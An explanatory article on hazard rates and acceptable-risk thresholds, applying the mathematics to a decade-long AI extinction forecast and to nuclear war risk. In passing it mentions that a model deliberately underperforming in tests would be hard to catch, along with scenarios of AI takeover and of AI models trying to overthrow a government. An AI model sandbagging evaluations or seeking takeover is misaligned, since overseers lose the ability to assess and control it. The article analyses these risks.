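# Probability of catastrophe per unit of time: constant and rising hazard rates, and how much risk in a year is acceptable

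## What a hazard rate is and how small daily risks add up

A hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Nineteenth-century marine and life insurers used hazard rates to work out profitable premiums, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute. Engineers call the same quantity a failure rate, and demographers call it the force of mortality. The event can be a patient's death, a fuel pump breakdown, a reactor accident, a nuclear war or human extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply the standard formulas to existential catastrophe, which they define as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero.

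Hazard rates matter because forecasters usually give one probability for a whole period, such as ten percent in ten years, while people have to decide what to do today. The same forecast fits a danger that is already at its full level and one that is close to zero now but climbs steeply later. It is also easy to overlook that a tiny daily risk can add up to a large one if it lasts.

### The rate, the running total and the chance of survival

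NIST compares a hazard rate to a speedometer reading. A reading of 45 miles an hour is the car's speed at that instant, and it may be different the next instant. Similarly, a hazard rate that is 1 in 100,000 per day today may be different next year.

The condition "given that it has not happened yet" changes the probability. *Basic Quantities and Models* (Rocke, 2024) compares the chance that someone who has just turned 30 dies in the next day with the chance that a newborn will die on that same day of life. The newborn's chance is smaller, because some babies die before they reach 30. Similarly, if the hazard rate of a catastrophe stays at 1 percent a year until it happens, today's chance of it happening in the hundredth year from now is only about 0.37 percent, because there is a 63 percent chance that it will have happened before then.

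An engineer with many copies of a machine can estimate its hazard rate by counting failures. If 1,000 pumps are still running at the start of their thirteenth month and two fail during it, the rate for that month is about 2 in 1,000. There aren't many civilisations to observe in this way, so the hazard rate of a global catastrophe has to come from models, analogies or judgement. The results of the formulas below are only as accurate as that estimate.

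The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, suggests thinking of it as the sum of the risks one faces from the start of the period to the end. The chance that the event has not happened by the end, called the survival probability, is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. The chance that it has happened is 1 − e^(−H).

The exponent is there because survival chances multiply. To survive a week, one has to survive each day in it. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day, each day multiplies the chance of survival by 0.99999, so the chance of surviving n days is 0.99999 to the power n. As the time steps get shorter, a product like this approaches e^(−H).

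The cumulative hazard H can be greater than one because it is not a probability. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI is 75 percent, which corresponds to an H of the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A yearly rate can also exceed one. *The Penna Model of Biological Aging* gives a death rate above one per year for the oldest Swedish men, although no more than 100 percent of them can die within the year. At a steady rate of exactly one per year, 63 percent would die within the year.

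### From one day to a century

At a constant rate of 1 in 100,000 per day, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.36 percent in a year, 3.6 percent in a decade and 31 percent in a century.

| Period | Daily risks simply added | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.365% | 0.364% |
| 10 years | 3.65% | 3.59% |
| 100 years | 36.5% | 30.6% |
| 1,000 years | 365% | 97.4% |

Simple addition counts the risk on day 30,000 in full, as if the world were certain to reach that day intact. This is nearly true for the first few years, but by the end of the century there is a 31 percent chance that the catastrophe has already happened, and it can happen only once. While H is small, addition overstates the probability by about H²/2. The gap is a negligible 0.07 percentage points for the decade, but almost six points for the century. As a working rule, adding is safe as long as the total stays below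 about 10 percent. At that level, it overstates the true probability by about a twentieth of its value.

The same steps in reverse convert the probability for a long period into a rate for a shorter one. If P is the probability for the whole period, then H = −ln(1 − P), and dividing H by the number of days gives the constant daily rate. A probability of 1 percent a year comes to about 1 in 36,000 per day. A 50 percent probability over a century corresponds to a constant rate of 0.69 percent a year. Simply dividing 50 percent by 100 gives 0.5 percent, which is too low by more than a quarter.

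The conversion depends on whether a figure is a hazard rate or the probability for a whole period. A rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent, as Gan calculates. If 1 percent is instead the probability for each whole month, H is the sum of −ln(1 − p) over the months, not the sum of p, as the lecture notes in Stanford University's *Survival analysis* explain. At 1 percent a month, the two methods agree to within a tenth of a percentage point over the year. At 10 percent a year for ten years, the result is 63 percent if the figure is a rate and 65 percent if it is a probability.

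### Rates that change

H is the area under the graph of the hazard rate against time, which makes the formulas for the main risk profiles easy to derive. In each formula, T is the length of the period, in the same unit of time as the rate.

A constant rate λ draws a rectangle of height λ and width T, so H = λT.

If the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by a per unit of time, it reaches aT after time T. H is the area of the triangle under the graph of the rate, so H = aT²/2. Doubling the period makes H four times as large.

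An exponentially rising rate starts at λ0 and grows by the same factor over equal periods, reaching λ0e^(gT) after time T, where g is the growth rate. The area under this curve is H = λ0(e^(gT) − 1)/g, the final rate minus the initial rate, divided by g. The rate doubles every (ln 2)/g, or about 0.69/g.

The next table applies the formulas to three daily rates of similar size. The constant rate is 1 in 100,000. The linear rate is zero today and rises by 1 in 100,000 each year. The exponential rate is 1 in 100,000 today and doubles every two years.

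| Risk profile | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.8% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Rising linearly | 4.5% | 17% | 52% |
| Rising exponentially | 4.8% | 28% | over 99.9% |

The two rising profiles are almost impossible to tell apart after five years but very different after twenty. An analyst who knew today's risk and its growth over the past few years would still have to guess which profile the risk was following, and their estimate of long-run risk would depend mostly on that guess.

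The profiles also differ in how the hazard is spread over time. With a constant rate, half of the cumulative hazard falls in the first half of the period. With a rate that rises linearly from zero, a quarter does. With a rate that rises exponentially, doubling ten times over the period, about 3 percent does. A first half without a catastrophe is therefore poor evidence against an exponentially rising rate.

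Rates can also fall. NIST describes a "bathtub curve" for most products, in which the failure rate starts high, drops quickly in the first weeks or months, stays flat for a long time, and then rises as parts wear out. Rodríguez points out that an event is bound to happen eventually only if H grows without limit. Any constant rate above zero, however small, makes H grow without limit. But if the rate falls fast enough, H levels off, and the event might never happen.

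### Gompertz's law

Human ageing is the most familiar example of an exponentially rising hazard rate. In a paper he read to the Royal Society in 1825, the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that death rates rise exponentially over much of adult life (Kirkwood 2015, *Deciphering death*). The usual rule of thumb is that they double about every eight years (*Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*).

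A daily risk of 1 in 100,000 is roughly the risk of death from all causes for a man of 43 or a woman of 52, according to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for the United States in 2023. If the man's risk stayed at that level, he would have an 81 percent chance of living to 100. Because the risk rises with age, his chance at the table's death rates is about 1 percent.

The exponential formula is much more accurate. Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, fitted Gompertz's law to American men in 2010–2019 and got a growth rate of 0.085 a year, a doubling time of just over eight years. Their curve has a death rate of 0.0017 a year at age 40 and 0.052 at age 80. Dividing the difference by 0.085 gives a cumulative hazard of 0.59, so under this curve 45 percent of men alive at 40 die before 80. The figure in the 2023 life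 table is 46 percent.

Gompertz's law is an approximation. Flietner and colleagues find that it fits from about age 40 onwards, and that infants and young adults die more often than it predicts. Even after 40, the risk does not double at a steady pace. In the 2023 table, men's yearly chance of death grows by 44 percent between 40 and 48 and by 132 percent between 80 and 88, though the average doubling time from 40 to 88 is about nine years for men and eight for women. Gompertz noticed that death rates at very old ages seem to climb more slowly than his law predicts. Researchers still argue over how much of this slowing is real and how much comes from bad records.

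A common refinement adds a constant to the growing rate to account for causes of death that do not depend on age. *Male mortality rates mirror mortality rates of older females* fits curves of this kind country by country. The same form could describe a catastrophe with a steady background risk and a newer, growing one. The total cumulative hazard is then the sum of the two risks' cumulative hazards.

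### What "linear" and "exponential" can mean

Both words cause trouble in discussions of catastrophic risk, because people apply them to different quantities without saying which.

"The risk grows linearly" may mean that the cumulative probability rises by the same amount every year. A small constant hazard rate produces nearly this pattern for a while, as the first table shows. The phrase may also mean that the hazard rate itself rises by the same amount every year, in which case the cumulative probability at first grows with the square of time.

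In a third case, the cumulative probability rises in a straight line to certainty, and the hazard rate rises faster and faster. Suppose the cumulative probability gains one percentage point a year for a hundred years. The chance of catastrophe in the first year is 1 in 100. Anyone who reaches the fifty-first year has 50 points of probability still ahead, so the chance in that year is 1 in 50. For those who reach the ninety-first year it is 1 in 10, and for those who reach the last year catastrophe is certain.

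The word "exponential" can describe either a growing hazard rate or a constant one. A hazard rate that is exponential grows by a constant factor per unit of time, as in Gompertz's law. But the *exponential distribution*, which Rocke calls the base distribution for survival analysis, has a constant hazard rate. It is named for the survival probability e^(−λT), which shrinks exponentially. Someone who says that the time until a catastrophe "is exponentially distributed" is therefore asserting a constant rate, while someone who says that the risk "is exponential" probably means that it is growing. One NIST chapter uses the word in both senses, for an "exponential" model of lifetimes with a constant failure rate and for an "exponential law" in which repair rates change over time.

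A cumulative probability can grow exponentially only for a while, because it can't exceed 100 percent. Starting from 1 percent and doubling every year, it would pass that limit in the seventh year. A hazard rate and H have no upper limit, so either can keep doubling. If H doubles every year, the cumulative probability takes about 2.7 years to go from 10 percent to 50 percent, and another 2.7 to reach 99 percent. So if an exponentially growing danger is known to continue growing at that pace, the event becomes nearly certain within a few years of the danger becoming noticeable. A forecaster who is unsure of the pace, or who thinks the growth may stop, has to average over many such curves, and the average is much flatter than any of the steep ones.

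### What an acceptable-risk threshold has to specify

An acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that a decision-maker will allow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that AI companies set limits on what a model can do, as a stand-in for risk, and did not seem to set thresholds of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes AI thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and cites "meaningful uplift", used of help with biological weapons, as a phrase too vague to enforce consistently. A number such as "1 percent" would help, but it is almost as vague unless the harm and the period are also stated.

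A hazard rate must be defined for a particular harm. The catastrophe in Gan's model is irreversible loss of control over AI, and the one in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's is the death of everyone or something equally bad and permanent. If people could lose control of AI and still live tolerably well, a 1 percent limit on loss of control is stricter than a 1 percent limit on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's catastrophe.

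A hazard rate must be stated per period or per some other unit of exposure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites limits per flight-hour in American aviation and per plant-year in British nuclear power. Multiplying such a limit by the number of hours flown or plants running gives the total risk it allows for the public. If airlines fly twice as many hours, they can have twice as many crashes and still meet the same limit.

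When several companies independently create a risk of the same catastrophe, their hazard rates add. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives an illustrative scenario in which three companies contribute equally to a total hazard and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Each company's hazard alone would give a probability of 37 percent, so all three would meet a limit of 40 percent per company. Risk can also be missed when companies measure only how much a new model adds compared with a baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline shifts, the absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

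Finally, whoever sets a threshold has to specify whether it limits the rate or the total. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per day permits a 31 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. A limit of 1 percent on the century's total is far stricter, but it would let a decision-maker take the entire 1 percent in one afternoon. It also leaves open what happens once the allowance is used up. If the decision-maker grants a new 1 percent every year, the limit applies only to the average rate, and over a century it allows a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. The choice between limiting the rate and limiting the total matters most when the danger comes from moving to a new condition (transition risk) rather than accruing for as long as a condition lasts (state risk). Spreading a dangerous move over more months can satisfy a monthly limit without lowering the total risk.

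## A ten-percent forecast for AI extinction, converted into a daily risk

In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low in the same post. He was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

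Converting a forecast into a daily rate requires both a harm and a period, and Hubinger named both. Many well-known figures have no period, so they can't be converted into a hazard rate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists two such figures, a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a 25 percent chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Some retellings also changed Hubinger's period. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, turns "within the next decade" into "by 2030", and a summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade". Ten percent by the end of 2030 would mean a constant risk of about 1 in 15,000 per day, more than double the figure for Hubinger's ten years.

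### The same ten percent under three risk profiles

If the forecast is exactly 10 percent, the cumulative hazard H is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, spread over 3,652 days. Hubinger said more than 10 percent, so the rates below are minimums for each profile. At 20 percent, they would all be slightly more than twice as high.

A constant rate comes to 1 in 35,000 per day from beginning to end.

If the daily risk rises linearly from zero, it must end at twice the constant rate, or 1 in 17,000, to reach the same total H. The first year contributes only a hundredth of H, so its average daily risk is about 1 in 350,000.

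If the hazard rate doubles every year and the first year contributes 1 unit of hazard, the later years contribute 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, for a ten-year total of 1,023 units. The last year therefore accounts for just over half of H, and the first year for less than a thousandth. The formula for an exponentially rising rate gives a starting risk of 1 in 5.1 million per day. After ten doublings, the daily risk is 1,024 times higher, at 1 in 5,000.

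| Risk profile | Daily risk at the start | Daily risk at the end | Chance of extinction in year 1 | Within 5 years | In year 10, if it has not happened before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 35,000 | 1.0% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Rising linearly | zero | 1 in 17,000 | 0.11% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Doubling yearly | 1 in 5.1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

All three profiles add up to a 10 percent risk over the decade, but today's risk is almost 150 times as high under the constant profile as under the one that doubles yearly. The doubling risk stays below the constant risk for more than seven of the ten years.

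The choice of doubling time matters even more than the choice between a straight line and an exponential:

| Doubling time | Daily risk at the start | Daily risk at the end | Share of H in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 in 136,000 | 1 in 13,500 | 23% |
| 2 years | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 9,700 | 30% |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 50% |
| 6 months | 1 in 2.6 billion | 1 in 2,500 | 75% |

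Shortening the doubling time from one year to six months cuts the starting risk by a factor of about 500 but only doubles the final risk. A forecaster who is certain of the 10 percent, but can't tell whether the danger doubles every six months or every three years, is uncertain about today's risk by a factor of 19,000. So a daily risk derived from a ten-year forecast depends mostly on the assumed doubling time.

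### "Low" today and ten percent in a decade

A constant rate would mean a 1 percent chance that everyone dies in the coming year. In the Gompertz curve for American men described earlier, that is roughly the yearly risk of death from all causes at age 61, and here it would apply to people of every age on top of the risks they already face. With about eight billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 35,000 per day means an expected 230,000 deaths a day, which it would be strange to call low. A constant rate would also make the AI of 2026 as dangerous as the AI of 2036, although Hubinger was concerned only with systems that do not exist yet. His two statements are consistent only if the rate rises.

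They don't settle how it rises. "Low" could describe the linear profile's 1 in 1,000 for the first year, the 1 in 10,000 that comes with yearly doubling, or something far smaller. It is also not a measurement. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reads part of the company's case as an argument from absence: Anthropic has seen models misbehave in worrying but not catastrophic ways, and has found no sign of secret misbehaviour. The commentary points out that a model that deliberately underperforms in tests would be hard to catch. Hubinger was also speaking of the risk from present models, which is only part of the risk on a given day, because a company may be training something more dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,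 found that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released.

If the danger comes from the arrival of superintelligence, it is largely a transition risk, and a smooth curve may not describe it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade, and a 20 percent chance that it kills everyone soon after arriving. The overall risk is then 10 percent. The hazard rate on any given day is about a fifth of the chance that superintelligence arrives that day, so it depends on when the forecaster expects the arrival. It rises as the most likely years approach and can fall afterwards.

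Some forecasters expect the risk to climb very early. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models might try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027. According to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he also puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if people built AI as fast and as carelessly as they could. A takeover might not kill everyone, so his figures are not directly comparable with Hubinger's. But the yearly-doubling profile gives only a 0.03 percent chance of extinction in the first two years, and someone who shares Christiano's view of 2027 would probably find that too low.

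Forecasts for several dates can identify a profile, at least roughly. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people forecast various catastrophes, among them AI causing extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report the median answers. The AI experts gave 0.02, 1.1 and 3 percent. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, gave 0.0001, 0.03 and 0.38 percent. Converting each answer to a cumulative hazard and subtracting the previous one gives the average daily risk in each period:

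| Period | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 2.9 billion |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 24 million |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 940,000 | 1 in 5.2 million |

Both groups expected the rate to rise steeply after 2030. In the second half of the century, the experts' rate falls by more than a quarter, while the superforecasters' rate keeps rising. The experts' decline would fit a belief that humanity faces a dangerous transition that it either survives or doesn't. These are medians taken separately for each date, so there may be no single forecaster whose estimates followed either pattern. The forecasts are also four years old and far below Hubinger's. The experts' median for the whole period to 2050 is about a ninth of the minimum he gave for ten years.

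### Averaging over profiles

Most people who think about it will not be sure which profile is right. If they want the chance of catastrophe today, they should average the daily risks, weighting each profile by how strongly they believe in it. Someone who gives equal weight to the constant rate and to yearly doubling gets

½ × (1/35,000) + ½ × (1/5,100,000) ≈ 1/69,000.

Over 99 percent of this comes from the constant profile, so the average is close to half the constant rate. It would be nearly the same if the danger in the steeper profile doubled every six months instead of every year. With only a 10 percent weight on the constant profile, today's expected risk is still about 1 in 330,000, more than fifteen times what yearly doubling alone would give. An estimate near 1 in 5 million requires ruling out the constant profile almost completely. Yearly doubling accounts for most of the risk only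 if the constant profile's weight is below about 1 in 150.

Hubinger's remark about present models is a reason to do that, but a single profile then dominates the average among the rising profiles too. Giving equal weight to doubling times of six months, one year and three years puts the risk today at about 1 in 400,000, and 97 percent of that comes from the three-year doubling time.

If a constant rate and a yearly doubling get equal weight, the expected daily risk rises only from 1 in 69,000 to 1 in 58,000 in the first five years, then climbs to 1 in 8,700 by the end of the decade, when the doubling profile accounts for most of it. Years without a catastrophe also shift the weights between the profiles, though only slightly here. So an uncertain forecaster should worry more about today than one who is confident that the risk grows exponentially, and less about 2036.

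Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on forecasting AI, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, because a few very dangerous possibilities can determine the mean even if most possibilities are fairly safe. Here, the average of 1 in 69,000 matches neither of the profiles used to calculate it. A geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, would give 1 in 420,000. When the essay was discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant defended a geometric mean of odds as a reasonable default for its data, while granting that there was a case for simple means too. For one person's divided belief about today's risk, though, the simple average follows from the rules of probability. If there is a 50 percent chance that the daily risk is 1 in 35,000, the overall risk can't be lower than 1 in 70,000. Bates's point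 is better taken as a reason to report, alongside the average, that half of the belief is on a risk 70 times smaller than that average.

Uncertainty about the level of danger also raises today's risk. A reader of *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* asked how to get a yearly risk from a long-range forecast when the rate is unknown. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI can't cause extinction, and a 20 percent chance that it poses a constant risk with even odds of killing everyone within ten years. The overall forecast is again 10 percent, but the expected risk today is 1 in 26,000 rather than 1 in 35,000. In the dangerous case, the rate is so high that the catastrophe may already have happened before the later years, so those years add less to the total and the risk at the start has to be higher to reach the same 10 percent.

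### Reasons for expecting a rising rate

The most direct evidence that AI development is accelerating comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR put the overall acceleration at about twofold, and its best guess was that about 80 percent of it came from the use of AI in research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration matters for safety "since it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

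Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

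More importantly, METR measured capability on well-specified tasks, and a hazard rate depends on more than that. A simple way to link the two is to assume that the danger doubles with every fixed step in capability. Suppose such a step used to take a year and now takes six months, and today's risk is 1 in 5.1 million per day. The chance of extinction would then reach 10 percent after five and a half years instead of ten, and 50 percent before the end of the seventh year. But a forecaster might be surer of the ten-year total than of today's risk. Hubinger gave his figure while writing that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, so he had presumably already allowed for some acceleration. With the total fixed at 10 percent, the shorter doubling time lowers today's risk to 1 in 2.6 billion. Faster progress can therefore raise the estimate of the ten-year risk or lower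 the estimate of today's, depending on which number the forecaster holds fixed.

Many people had apparently not allowed for this acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who now expect superintelligence sooner are moving hazard towards the present, which raises their estimate of today's risk.

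A second argument assumes that the hazard rate is proportional to the amount of computing power available, so if computing power grows exponentially, the hazard rate does too. But several kinds of computing power are growing at different speeds. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the hazard rate grew at that speed, a ten-year total of 10 percent would put today's risk at 1 in 310,000. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every six months or a little less. For the same ten-year total, that growth would put today's risk at 1 in 2.6 billion or lower. Nobody has measured whether the hazard rate is proportional to computing power. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so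 capability can speed up while the growth of computing power does not. At best, the argument gives a reason to expect exponential growth at an unknown rate, and averaging over the possible rates gives the flatter curve described above again.

Improving safeguards counteract the growing danger. If the danger from AI doubles every year but the chance that safeguards fail halves every two years, the hazard rate doubles only every two years. If safeguards improve as fast as the danger grows, the rate is constant, and if they improve faster, it falls. Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times expect something like this. They cite nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug as cases where people fixed problems as they emerged. People survived all of these dangers and could learn from them, but a danger that caused extinction would leave no one to add it to the list. The argument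 is stronger for the smaller accidents that may come before a catastrophe, if people respond to them in time.

The evidence from inside Anthropic is not very encouraging on this point. The company has built automated tools for auditing its models and tests them in staged scenarios. But according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, it had to freeze and overhaul part of its training infrastructure because its checks were struggling to keep up with the new testing environments it was creating. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hadshar records that some forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected regulation to work and AI to help with safety research, while others thought safety research was progressing more slowly than AI itself.

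There is also a large gap between being very capable and being able to kill everyone. Forecasters in the tournament argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that millions live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to go after them. In line with this, the AI experts thought a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity was about 17 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but only four times as likely by 2100. They seem to have expected the gap to narrow as AI gets more powerful.

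Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises the best-known attempt to work through the gap, a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but thought AI could plausibly make the planet uninhabitable by secretly producing enough powerful greenhouse gases. The article argues that an AI able to take over industry on that scale could also make more warheads. This is a fair objection, but it weakens RAND's conclusion about nuclear war as much as its climate scenario.

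If such obstacles are real, they mostly change how the risk is spread over the ten years. An AI that needs people to run power stations and factories can't safely do without those people, so the hazard rate of extinction would stay close to zero until robots or other machines could take over that work, and might then rise quickly. The obstacles reduce the ten-year total only if they last for most of that period.

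### Whether the ten percent means anything

All of these conversions take the 10 percent as given. Critics reply that it has no basis. Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of the site AI as Normal Technology, make the longest version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody has justified any particular figure for AI well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

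They consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no similar cases of extinction by AI, and they find that proposed comparisons, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Someone estimating the risk of an asteroid impact can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts using physics, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The forecaster is left with judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that it doesn't show on a graph.

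Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a track record cannot, in practice, reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Another knows it too but never reports anything below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the first would score better, one would have to grade about a hundred million forecasts from each under the common logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score. Underestimating small risks, however, can ruin a forecaster's score, since the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty for giving a zero to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has an incentive to report the upper end of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting.

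*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues for giving numbers anyway. People who refuse to give a probability still act on one, and they use words such as "negligible" that different readers understand very differently. Nuclear escalation also has hardly any precedents, yet analysts still find it worth estimating. Numbers also help people follow a changing situation. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were confidently predicting that it would not happen. This example is good support for forecasting wars but weaker support for forecasting extinction, because there have been many wars and this question had an answer within weeks.

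The essay's AI example imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction figure to one in a thousand after such an attack. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1 percent chance of the attack, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction after it, already comes to 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the original figure. One can catch the mistake only because the beliefs are stated as numbers, and it would have gone unnoticed if the person had said "very unlikely, though I would worry more after an attack."

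The track records available since then do little to support either side. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI progressed faster than almost everyone had expected. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of 25 percent and the superforecasters 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended trusting the superforecasters over the AI experts, if either group was to be trusted. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these short-range questions had no measurable relation to what people believed about extinction. So far, then, short-range accuracy has not helped to identify the right long-range estimate.

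A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor raised what may be the most serious objection to their position. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. They anticipate this objection and answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That principle concerns when governments may use their power, and one can accept it without learning anything about how large the risk is. Another reader asked what the forecasts assume about human behaviour. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, since making a system do what its owner wants is part of making a product that sells. Hubinger did not say whether his 10 percent accounts for the efforts people will make because forecasts like his worry them.

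The objection applies more strongly to the daily risk than to the ten-year forecast. The 10 percent is one person's judgement, and the daily figure adds a second judgement, about the profile, with a much wider range. Observation will not settle which profile is right soon, because a year without extinction is only 1 percent more likely under yearly doubling than under a constant rate. This uncertainty doesn't matter for some decisions, since anyone who accepts even a tenth of Hubinger's figure has reason to spend heavily on safety research. It matters a great deal for a limit on the current rate, which some people have proposed for AI. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per day would rule out the constant profile immediately, but a risk that doubles every year could stay under it until well into the sixth year.

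## Nuclear war: what decades without one show about the yearly risk

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Those 81 years provide far more evidence than anyone has about extinction by AI, and they rule out some estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war. But the yearly rates consistent with that record differ by a factor of hundreds or more, so analysts who want a single estimate have also had to use crises, false alarms and their own judgement.

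### Hellman's 1 percent a year

Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford University, estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the risk of a full-scale nuclear war is roughly 1 percent a year. He thinks this is unacceptable because the risk accumulates. A rate of 1 percent a year is only about 1 in 36,500 per day, close to the constant rate implied by Hubinger's ten percent. But over 80 years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.8 and the chance of war is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 percent.

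He first estimated the rate in 2008 by multiplying the steps of one path to war, a new crisis over Cuba. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students, gives the numbers:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three in 50 years |
| The event becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
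| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Full-scale war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |

The product is 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Hellman treats this range as a lower bound because a war could start in many other ways.

The product of the first two steps depends only on there having been one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. Hellman's three events were the American missiles in Turkey that led to the crisis of 1962, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and an American missile defence system in eastern Europe. If he had left out Reagan's threat, the first number would have fallen to 4 percent and the second would have risen to 1 in 2, but their product would still be 2 percent a year. Hellman later merged the two steps, reasoning that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

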